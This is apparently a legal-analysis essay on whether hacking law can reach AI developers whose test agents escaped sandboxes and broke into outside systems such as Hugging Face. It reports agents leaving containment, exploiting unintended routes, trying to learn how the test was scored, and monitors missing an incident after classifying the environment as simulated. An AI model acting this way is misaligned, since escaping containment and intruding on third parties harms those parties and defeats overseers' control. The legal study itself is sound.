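These excuses depend heavily on what the testers had said. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had noted that the site was out of bounds, so they made no comparable mistake. Mythos 5 would also find it harder to claim a mistake in AISI's exercise, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

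One could avoid the puzzle about belief by judging only conduct. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes holding AI systems to the standard courts apply to people in contract and negligence cases, where hidden intentions often matter little. Mythos 5 would do badly by this standard, since a reasonable contestant would have stopped to think well before the search for cryptocurrency. But failing the standard shows carelessness, and the CFAA requires intention. In a 1961 murder case, English judges inferred intent from what a reasonable person would have foreseen. That test was soon dropped because, as Ashton recounts, it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

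### What an agent's intent could prove

Even if an AI agent cannot be a defendant, it can still provide evidence against people. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat a system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a sign of how much care went into it, and then to trace each of these back to the humans who built, deployed or used the system. Ashton suggests that an accepted test for an algorithm's intent would make it harder for its owner to claim ignorance of what it was going to do.

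Ordinarily, helping or encouraging a crime is an offence only if somebody commits the crime, and an agent that is not a legal person cannot commit one. An engineer therefore cannot be the agent's accomplice. The prosecutor would have to show either that the engineer used the agent as a tool, which requires intent on the engineer's part, or that the law attributes the agent's purpose to the company.

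The agent's reasoning could still settle some facts. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning makes it very hard to argue that the intrusion was a malfunction, and it shows what an employee who read the logs at the time would have learned. In Anthropic's case, the models' confusion is evidence of the testers' mistake, because the prompt contained the false statement about internet access.

A judge would probably admit such logs. The Federal Rules of Evidence restrict hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but they define a statement as something a *person* asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program had made it. A court might hesitate to extend that logic to an agent's reasoning, which reads much more like testimony than a map marker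 does. If it did, though, it would admit the reasoning because the agent is not a person, which is also why the agent could not be prosecuted.

Anyone relying on the logs would still have to persuade the court that they were reliable. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Jurors reading the same reasoning would need an expert to tell them that other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, had mostly recognised that the environment was real.

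## What the developer's staff must have intended or known

If an AI agent cannot be a defendant, a prosecutor needs a person with a guilty mind, and the obvious candidates are the OpenAI employees who set up and ran the hacking test. None of them typed the commands that broke into Hugging Face, but an American court has already dealt with a programmer, Morris, whose worm did far more than he wanted. On Schneier on Security, Schneier asked how the Hugging Face intrusion differed from the Morris worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab"; the difference is that Morris released the worm himself.

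### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. He wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was, and he chose to do it with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He designed the worm to get into other people's machines by using bugs in two common programs, exploiting a feature that let trusted users of one computer onto another without a password, or guessing passwords. These details come from the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

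Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself. He worried that other programmers would defeat this check by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often these checks would happen, and copies accumulated.

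On 2 November Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. It infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. The same article quotes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, who called the Hugging Face incident the "most consequential hack" since.

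At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and by doing so damaged information or kept people from using it, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. He had some support in the legislative history, since a House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage".

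The appeals court disagreed and upheld the conviction. In the 1984 version of the statute, Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access, and the judges took this to be deliberate. They added that Congress had raised the standard to protect people who stumble into somebody else's files, which is a concern about access. The trial judge had sentenced Morris to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to pay the cost of his supervision.

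Congress has rewritten the offence since then, but a deliberate intruder can still be guilty of causing damage they did not intend. The Ninth Circuit also rejected Morris's argument in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), which Kerr cites in an older article in the *New York University Law Review*.

### Releasing a program and losing one

*Morris* rules out several excuses that a developer might try. Morris was convicted even though he meant to expose poor security, tried to limit the worm's effects, and tried to stop it once he saw what was happening. His guilt also did not depend on his having chosen the individual machines. Cohen and colleagues rely on the case for a similar reason in their alert for Ballard Spahr, noting that the worm spread and did damage without further direction from its creator.

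However, Morris meant the worm to enter other people's computers, and he did not dispute this on appeal. He conceded that he was guilty of a lesser CFAA offence, which punished intentional trespass into government computers, and argued only about the harm and whether he was an outsider. He misjudged how many copies the worm would make, whereas OpenAI's staff, by the company's account, misjudged whether the agents could get out at all.

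Morris's case would match an AI agent's escape from a test environment if he had tested his worm on a closed network at Cornell and it had spread to the internet on its own. The court's reading of the statute would then have helped him. Under that reading, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove any intent to cause damage but must still prove that the defendant intended the access. Morris would have had a good defense on that point if he had tried to keep the worm on a closed network.

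The tests at Irregular fall somewhere in between. When an invented target shared its web address with a real company, the testers wanted the agents to break into whatever they found at that address, so in that sense they intended the access. Their defence is that they thought the target was theirs. Kerr notes that most unauthorised-access statutes require the defendant to know about both the access and the lack of authorisation, so a sincere mistake about who owned the target, even a careless one, should be enough to avoid conviction.

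### The Porsche case

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* is the closest case to *Morris* in which the defendant is a company. Kent Bowen alleged that during a holiday weekend promotion in May 2020, the radio company Sirius XM, with Porsche's help, sent his 2011 Porsche Panamera a signal that made its communications unit restart almost continuously, damaging equipment and draining the battery. *Computers on Wheels* (2021), by the law firm Seyfarth, describes the ruling as apparently the first to apply the CFAA to computers installed in vehicles.

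Porsche asked the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing in part that Bowen had not shown that Porsche, rather than Sirius, intended to access the unit. The judge refused. He wrote that intent under the CFAA requires only that the access "not be a careless or inadvertent mistake", and he found it enough that Bowen alleged Porsche had intentionally accessed the units by sending or facilitating the update.

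Nobody at Porsche would have wanted to ruin a customer's battery, but by Bowen's account the company deliberately helped to send something into his car. Morris likewise deliberately sent his worm into other people's computers. No one at OpenAI deliberately sent anything to Hugging Face.

The judge's wording comes from a Senate report, which went on to explain that Congress wanted to reach people who show "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization", as the Second Circuit noted in *Morris*. That leaves out an engineer who knows that agents may well get out of the test and merely takes the chance. A plaintiff could still argue from the judge's wording alone that if an agent then enters an outside computer, the access is intentional, because it is a stretch to call it inadvertent and "careless" seems too mild.

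*Bowen* is also weak authority. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and Porsche said it would prove that it could not update the units remotely. The parties later proposed a settlement, according to a further update from Seyfarth.

### When certainty might be enough

Purpose is the clearest form of intent, but a person can also act while practically certain of the result. Suppose a tester has run the same evaluation 50 times with an open internet connection, and the agents broke into an outside company every time. A tester who then starts run 51 may sincerely hope the agents won't do it again, but is practically certain that they will.

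It is debatable whether that tester intentionally accesses the next company's computers. Judges have traditionally counted practical certainty as a kind of intent, although the Model Penal Code separates the two. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, which suggests that it wanted more than knowledge, but it did so to protect people who open the wrong file by mistake, and the tester has made no such mistake. It would be odd to treat the tester differently from Morris, who also released a program he expected to enter other people's machines, and a court might well convict.

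In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Voss imagines telling a bot to make as much money as possible and then finding that it has robbed a bank. Voss thinks it can't be right that nobody has committed a crime, but under the usual rules the owner's guilt depends on what the owner expected the bot to do. Voss also describes a Swiss art collective that gave a bot $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items on darknet markets. In 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. Those markets are full of drug dealers, so the artists could be fairly sure the bot would eventually buy drugs. They were therefore closer to knowing what their bot would do than OpenAI's staff were. The police held the bot for three months and then dropped the case without charging anyone.

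### Wilful blindness

Prosecutors can sometimes make up for a defendant's lack of knowledge by showing that the defendant took care not to find out. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's fryer, using one sold abroad that it knew would carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found none, and Pentalpha started selling the fryers to an American company.

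The lower court had held it was enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, because someone can disregard a risk without thinking it highly probable or taking steps to avoid finding out. Pentalpha still lost, partly because it had withheld information from its lawyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the Supreme Court's stricter standard may apply in every federal criminal case that requires proof of knowledge.

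Most criticism of OpenAI resembles the test that the Supreme Court rejected. Critics accuse the company of going ahead despite a known risk and of failing to watch its agents closely enough. Poor monitoring does not amount to wilful blindness. An engineer would be wilfully blind if they saw strange outgoing traffic, thought the agents were probably inside another company, and switched off the logs to avoid finding out, but nobody has reported anything like that.

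Even then, wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. It could show that the engineer knew an intrusion lacked permission, but not that the engineer wanted the intrusion. It would matter more under the fraud offence and § 1030(a)(5)(A), which require knowing access and knowing transmission respectively. But the first also requires intent to defraud and the second intent to cause damage, and wilful blindness cannot establish either.

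### What OpenAI's staff could have foreseen

Critics often point to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, because two of its authors worked at OpenAI. *ExploitGym* counted a run as a success only if the agent captured the flag by exploiting the flaw it had been assigned, so 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags did not count. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 69 of its 226 flags in unintended ways.

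Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and looked for a different way in. This closely resembles what happened in July, when agents with impossible targets also looked for another route. Voss concludes that OpenAI "said it could happen".

This reads too much into the paper, because the agents in those runs were still attacking the software on the test machine, and the paper contains no example of one leaving the test to attack somebody else. Its academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the tests. At most, the two co-authors from OpenAI knew that agents being tested did not stick to the assigned flaw. A prosecutor would need to show what the staff running the July test knew,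 and that they expected the agents to carry this behaviour outside the test.

The paper also reports an experiment with OpenAI's normal safety filters turned on. The filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it did nothing beyond reconnaissance. Voss expects lawyers to use this result in a negligence case, since it shows that OpenAI had an effective safeguard and left it off. But the result also supports the testers' reason for turning the filters off, since GPT-5.5 would have looked harmless with them on.

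Other warnings came from actual escapes. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and that it did. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, that another unreleased model had got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape counts against the staff only if they knew about it before the agents reached Hugging Face.

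The events at OpenAI in early July are probably the most important evidence. After the outage on 4 July, staff blocked weaknesses in the package service before restarting the hacking tests, so somebody knew that the service was vulnerable. The decision to restart looks much worse if they also knew that agents had already used the service to reach the internet than if they thought they were making an ordinary repair to an overloaded server.

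In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI's staff saw the signs, and recklessness depends on whether they did. Foreseeability is a test for negligence, which does not depend on what the staff actually thought. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public-interest law nonprofit makes the stronger allegation in its own suit that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, but the nonprofit has yet to prove this.

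The sandbox is strong evidence, and OpenAI's best, that the escape was not the aim, because people don't normally build a barrier around something they want to get out. But it also shows that OpenAI had thought about escapes, which helps a prosecutor who is trying to prove awareness of the risk.

OpenAI can also say that it followed standard practice, which matters because recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Wang and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved researchers. But those programmes removed only the outside filters, so the models could still refuse, and GPT-5.4 did so 36 times. In July OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse, and one of them was a more capable, unreleased model. A jury could accept that switching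 off filters is normal and still think that OpenAI needed a better sandbox for this combination.

The evidence supports a reasonable case that the staff were negligent. It might also show that they were reckless about an escape, depending on what they understood when they restarted the tests. It falls far short of showing that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or was practically certain that they would enter some outside company's systems.

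### Why the lawyers disagree

Some of the disagreement among experts comes from using "reckless" in different senses. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says the company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Most criminal lawyers would call that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues apply a lower standard when they argue that OpenAI may have disregarded a known risk. They can therefore find a prosecution more plausible than Calo does without disagreeing much with him about what OpenAI's staff knew.

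Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence. It would show that staff took the risk seriously, but it would also prove that they knew about it, which is usually the hardest part of recklessness to establish. If the company recorded a serious risk and then did little about it, the record would help the prosecution.

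Above the Law compares the test to a car crash test, where removing the brakes does not automatically make the crash a crime. That is a fair answer to the complaint about safeguards, but it is less convincing about the sandbox, because a crash test takes place on a closed track and the people who run it are responsible for keeping the track closed. The article also observes that the models themselves were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face. Voss correctly objects that the intent has to belong to a defendant.

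In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Department of Justice's computer-crime section, would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present statute. Johnson also reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm is right, and the comparison shows how serious the conduct was. But the substitution also adds a human being who decided to break in, which is what the prosecution lacks.

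Several commentators think that this gap will be common. Newman (2026), in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*, reports that experts think hacking laws seem a poor fit because they require intent. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead. An article on Just Security attributes the gap to the unpredictability of generative AI, which can cause harm without anyone being clearly at fault. California uses the same unpredictability against OpenAI, alleging that the company knew its models could behave destructively. Both can be right, because staff who know that a model is unpredictable are aware of a risk but can hardly be certain what the model will do.

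### Whether a second escape would be different

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks that after several of these incidents, a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing". Kajunju told Johnson that only the company involved in the first incident could say it had not known what its agents might do: "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore." Calo similarly thinks showing that someone could have anticipated an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

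Calo's point is easier to accept. After July, no serious developer can claim that nobody had thought an agent might leave a test and attack a third party. That makes negligence and recklessness easier to prove. It doesn't establish knowledge, which requires practical certainty that agents will escape, not just awareness that they can.

A developer that runs enough tests, however, could become practically certain that some agent will break into something, while having no reason to expect it in any given run. Anthropic found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a developer repeated that number of runs under the same conditions, and each run independently had that chance of an intrusion, the chance of at least one more would be about 99.8%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since four of the six runs involved the same badly named target.

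Criminal courts are unlikely to treat that kind of forecast as knowledge. A construction company that builds enough tower blocks can be almost sure that someone will eventually die on one of its sites, but we don't say it knowingly kills its workers. The position changes if a manager knows a particular scaffold is broken and sends people up it.

How the second escape happened would therefore matter a lot. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, warns against conflating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, which arose from different failures of control. A developer learns little from the flaw in OpenAI's package service about whether its own supplier has left an internet connection open. If the agents escape through a fault that the developer had found and left in place, its staff will find it much harder to defend themselves.

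The Hugging Face attack was arguably a second escape, since agents had already reached the internet through the same package service in May. On Kajunju's reasoning, the company no longer had an excuse by July if its staff knew about the earlier escape. Even if they did, they had tried to close the gap before starting again, so it is hard to argue that they were certain the agents would get through.

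California says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The dates of the attacks matter more than the dates of their discovery, because only an attack that took place after July could help show whether OpenAI's staff learned from what happened that month. An intrusion from the spring could not, even if it was discovered in the autumn.

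Congress could close the gap by making it a crime to recklessly cause an intrusion. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, partly because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A neutral recklessness offence is possible, but it would also apply to a student who loses control of a worm on a closed network and to any company whose badly tested software ends up in someone else's system.

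## How an agent's act could become the company's crime

A company has no mind, so American law attributes its people's acts and intentions to it. That makes a company fairly easy to convict once an employee has committed a crime. In the Hugging Face case, nobody has identified such an employee, so a prosecutor who wanted to convict OpenAI would have to establish criminal intent some other way.

### When an employee's crime is the company's

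The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). In 1904 the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was normally 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of that to keep the sugar from being shipped by water. The Elkins Act prohibited such refunds, and a jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager. The manager's fines came to $6,000 and the railroad's to $108,000.

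The railroad argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that no board of directors has the power to authorise a crime. The Court saw no good reason why companies should not be held responsible for the "knowledge and purposes of their agents" when those agents act within their authority. It also reasoned that the refunds brought in business for the railroads, and that the government had never managed to enforce the laws against such refunds while only individuals faced punishment.

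The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, an overview from 2013, gives the modern federal test. An officer, employee or agent must commit the offence, must do so within the scope of the job, and must intend at least partly to benefit the company. If all of that is true, the company is guilty even if it had told the person not to do it. Many states are more lenient and often require the involvement of senior managers, as the Model Penal Code does. (British law also looks to senior managers.)

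If an OpenAI engineer had deliberately sent agents into Hugging Face to fetch private test files the company wanted, OpenAI would be guilty along with the engineer, even if this broke its written policies. But if every employee wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox, there is no guilty intention to attribute to the company.

### Adding up what different employees knew

A prosecutor might try to establish the company's state of mind by combining what different employees knew. The main authority for this is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided in 1987. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash, using several cheques at a time. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size and didn't, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

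The trial judge had told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide their work into compartments and should not escape liability just because no single employee had all the information.

This could matter at OpenAI, where one team might have known that the package service had weaknesses, another that agents had been using it in strange ways, and a third that a new round of hacking tests was about to start. Under the bank rule, the company would have known all three things, even if no single employee did.

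Other courts have been wary of the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to apply it to Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor that the government accused of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The trial judge had told the jury to pool everything the employees knew. Under that instruction, the company could lose even if no single person knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if it had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict. The case was civil and concerned a statute with its own definition of knowledge, so the bank rule still applies to criminal cases in the First Circuit. But the judges repeated their earlier doubts about whether a company can have a "collective intent" that none of its employees has.

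They pointed out that the bank case had not gone that far either, because its proof of intent depended on particular employees. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file a report because the man was "a good customer".

Even if a court accepted the doctrine in full, the prosecutor could use it to prove only knowledge. The combined knowledge of OpenAI's staff might show that the company was well aware of the risk of an escape, but it would not show that the company intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

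The jury in the bank's case could also find that the bank had acted wilfully if its failure to file came from "flagrant organizational indifference". Such indifference would not be enough to convict OpenAI under the CFAA. The bank's crime was failing to file reports the law required, and a company can break a duty like that by not caring about it. The CFAA imposes no duty to keep AI agents contained, and a company that doesn't care whether its agents get out has still not intentionally accessed anyone's computer.

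### Putting software in the employee's place

The agents themselves had something like a purpose, at least on a functional account of intent. If an AI agent counted as an "agent" in the legal sense, a prosecutor could try to attribute that purpose to OpenAI, as the Supreme Court attributed the traffic managers' purposes to the railroad.

The shared word "agent" is misleading, however. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006 and the usual reference on this area of law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A computer program is not a person and cannot agree to anything, so the Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. Even a ship, which a court can hold liable under maritime law, cannot be an agent. The Restatement does not bind courts,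 but they often follow it, and the Ninth Circuit took much the same view when it called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool.

If the AI is a tool, the commands it ran on Hugging Face's servers were OpenAI's commands, which helps prove the conduct element. But a tool has no intention to attribute to its owner, so the mental element has to come from a human, and no human seems to have had it. An agent's intention might be attributed to the company, but the law does not recognise the AI as an agent. To convict OpenAI without a guilty employee, the prosecutor would need a court to treat the same software as a tool for the conduct element and as an employee for the mental element.

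One argument for allowing this is that hacking law will become less effective if companies replace staff with software whose intentions have no legal weight. The Supreme Court extended criminal liability to the railroad because the law would otherwise have been ineffective. The law can also hold someone liable for the acts of another whom it doesn't recognise as a person. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but whose masters were liable for their business dealings. A master who had ordered a deal was liable in full, but if the slave had been managing a fund on the master's behalf, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

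But the Roman rule was about paying debts, and nobody treated the master as guilty. *New York Central* doesn't help much either, because the Elkins Act treated the acts of a railroad's employees as the railroad's own, and the CFAA has no similar provision for software. As Mukherjee and Chang note, corporate criminal liability still requires a culpable human whose intent the law can impute to the company. A court that dropped this requirement would create a new kind of criminal liability, which is a job for Congress.

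Even then, OpenAI might be acquitted, because the person whose intent counts must have meant to benefit the company. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass it. An employee who burgles another firm to cheat on an internal exam is not acting for the benefit of the employer, who set the exam to find out what the employee can do. The theory would be much stronger against a company whose sales agent hacked a competitor to win orders.

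### Causing a crime through somebody innocent

Criminal law has long been able to convict people who use others to commit their crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife knew nothing about the poison and was not guilty. Saunders was guilty of murder, although he had not handed the child the apple. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent.

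The federal version, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". The go-between does not have to be guilty of anything, and the wording does not require it to be a person. Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent for this reason.

Section 2(b) also weakens the defence that § 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA does not cover people who merely cause access, because it makes someone who wilfully causes access as guilty as someone who types the commands. An engineer who told an agent to break into Hugging Face could not escape liability by arguing that the agent carried out the break-in.

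The word "willfully" makes § 2(b) hard to apply to OpenAI, because the person behind the act must have intended it to happen, along with whatever else the offence requires. Saunders knew the apple was poisoned. If he had instead kept rat poison in an unlabelled jar and his wife had cooked with it by mistake, he might have been guilty of a lesser crime of carelessness, but not of murder. OpenAI's staff are much closer to the second case, because they had tried to keep their agents in a sandbox. Without the requirement of intent, § 2(b) would make a criminal of everyone whose conduct led to somebody else's crime.

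Krook, who writes mostly about English law, finds the same gap using the example of an imaginary agent that sets up an illegal pyramid scheme for an unsuspecting user and hires people online to help. The helpers may not know what they are part of either, so possibly nobody is guilty. Krook considers this unjust to the victims and points out that it deters no one. Krook also cites a real case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, where an agent in training started mining cryptocurrency although its task did not require it.

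### Proposals to fill the gap

One way out of the dilemma is to make the AI a legal person, perhaps with compulsory insurance to pay its victims. The European Parliament once suggested exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. According to Mukherjee and Chang, EU advisory bodies rejected the idea, partly because developers might use such a person to shield themselves. The objection is serious, because a developer could let the AI take the blame and carry on as before.

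Krook would make users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would make knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards an offence of intent. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks, along with corporate governance duties. Strict liability would close the gap, since the prosecutor would not have to prove any state of mind. But it would also criminalise a developer that had built an excellent sandbox but been unlucky, and it might discourage developers from testing dangerous abilities.

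Specific duties seem more promising. Congress could require developers to contain hacking tests to a certain standard and report escapes promptly, and make it a crime to wilfully neglect those duties. The company's crime would then be an omission, like the bank's, and its indifference could be enough to convict it. Nobody would need to decide what the agents intended. But the crime would be bad containment rather than the break-in, so a developer that met the standard would be innocent even if its agents did enormous damage.

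Mukherjee and Chang propose to leave the offences unchanged and change how courts look for fault. Their method, operational agency, uses the system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence about the people behind it. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. An instruction to maximise user engagement regardless of the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence. If the system had logged a prediction of the harm, the court would treat the developer as having known about it. The court would then draw a graph of everyone involved, giving more weight to the links between the system and the people who did most to shape the harmful behaviour. A developer would not be at fault for behaviour that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

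OpenAI would probably not be convicted of hacking under this method. It set the agents the goal of exploiting a flaw on a test machine, which is poor evidence that anyone wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The missing safeguards are evidence of how careful the company was, not of what it intended. The agents' logs are more damaging, because many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But treating a developer as knowing whatever is in its logs relies on constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge it ought to have had. That standard is sensible for negligence, but applying it to a crime of intent would mean convicting people because of text they had never read.

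The method could also give developers a reason to keep fewer logs, since every recorded warning would count against them. Mukherjee and Chang could answer that a developer who deliberately avoids finding out is wilfully blind, but proving why a company chose not to record something is hard. They also accept that some new behaviour may be impossible to trace to particular design choices. Their worked examples come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and the method seems much more useful in civil cases than in a hacking prosecution.

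### Which people could face charges

Acting for the company is not a defence for employees. At OpenAI, the obvious people to investigate would be the engineers who started the runs, whoever approved the restart on 7 July, and any executive who approved testing with safeguards removed. Seniority makes little legal difference. Each would be guilty of a CFAA offence only if they had the required intention themselves or knowingly helped somebody who did.

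Under an exception called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to do so can be guilty without having taken part. The Congressional Research Service traces the doctrine's prominence to two Supreme Court cases about food and drug law. The doctrine is unlikely to apply to the CFAA's hacking offences, which all mention a state of mind, because it belongs to public-welfare statutes that mention none.

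An employee who covers up an intrusion risks separate criminal charges. Someone commits the federal crime of misprision by knowing that another person has committed a felony, failing to report it and actively concealing it. If nobody committed a felony, there is no misprision, but someone who destroyed logs during an investigation could still be charged with obstruction. There is no sign of a cover-up at OpenAI, which announced its models' part in the attack the day after staff found the Hugging Face credentials.

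That would count in the company's favour if prosecutors found a guilty employee and had to decide whether to charge the company as well. The Department of Justice's guidelines direct them to consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company had done similar things before, and whether it disclosed the problem, cooperated and compensated the victims. Companies seldom go to trial. They usually plead guilty or accept conditions in return for a deferred prosecution.

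Blame may fall on whichever individual was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Mukherjee and Chang recount that a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors charged the safety driver, the employee supervising the car from inside, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

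The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver was distracted and failed to watch the road. Endangerment in Arizona requires only recklessness, so prosecutors did not have to show that the driver meant to hurt anyone. The CFAA has no comparable offence, so an engineer at OpenAI is much better protected than the driver was.

That protection would shrink if Congress made it a crime to cause an intrusion recklessly. Hacking tests don't normally have a safety driver, but after July a developer might reasonably appoint someone to watch the agents and stop them if they get out. Nobody can read the commands of several hundred agents as they run. Without automatic alarms and the authority to shut everything down, the person watching would have very little control over what happened but would still be the easiest person to charge.

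## The same intrusion with different people behind it

Suppose an AI agent finds an employee's stolen password, uses it to log in to an American company's private customer database, and reads the records without altering anything. The company notices and spends $50,000 hiring investigators and replacing its passwords.

A human who did this on purpose would be guilty of obtaining information under § 1030(a)(2)(C) of the CFAA. The damage offences would not apply because the agent impaired nothing. The $50,000 clean-up cost counts as loss under the U.S. Code, but it is not one of the factors that raise the maximum sentence for obtaining information from one year to five.

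The company gave nobody permission to access its database, so authorisation is in doubt only where a government claims a legal power to enter without permission. The cases below differ in who accessed the database, what that person intended, and whether an organisation is legally responsible.

### An extortionist, and a customer with a lawful errand

An extortionist tells the agent to break in and copy the customer records, then emails the company to demand money for keeping them secret. The agent is the extortionist's tool, and if a court doubted that the extortionist "accessed" the database, § 2(b) would cover wilfully causing the access. The maximum sentence for the intrusion is five years because the motive is money. The demand is a separate offence under § 1030(a)(7), which covers threats to reveal information obtained from a protected computer without authorisation and also carries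 a maximum of five years. The person making the threat need not be the one who broke in, so the offence would also cover someone who found the copied records and made the same demand.

The extortionist might leave nearly everything to the agent, including the choice of victim. That would be no defence, because the statute requires intentional access to "a computer", not to a particular one, and Morris was guilty even though he hadn't chosen the machines. Finding the extortionist is the harder problem. In one of Krook's scenarios, nobody can establish an anonymous user's intent, and the best evidence of it, the instructions to the agent, may exist only on the user's own computer.

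Now suppose that a shop owner has asked the agent to find out what local wholesalers charge. The agent finds the stolen password and logs in to look for a price list. Under *Perplexity*, the shop owner may well be the one who accessed the database, at least if the agent ran on the shop's computer. But the owner did not know that the agent would use somebody else's login, and so lacked the required intent. The company that supplies the agent did not intend the login either.

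The shop owner could still become guilty later. If the agent reports that it has used an employee's login and asks whether to go on, and the owner tells it to, the access from then on is intentional. The Department of Justice lists a defendant's own statements among the ways to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and the chat history would contain those statements. If the owner instead tells the agent to stop but keeps the price list, keeping it might break trade-secret law, but it is not access to a computer.

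### Whether "employing AI agents" covers the customer

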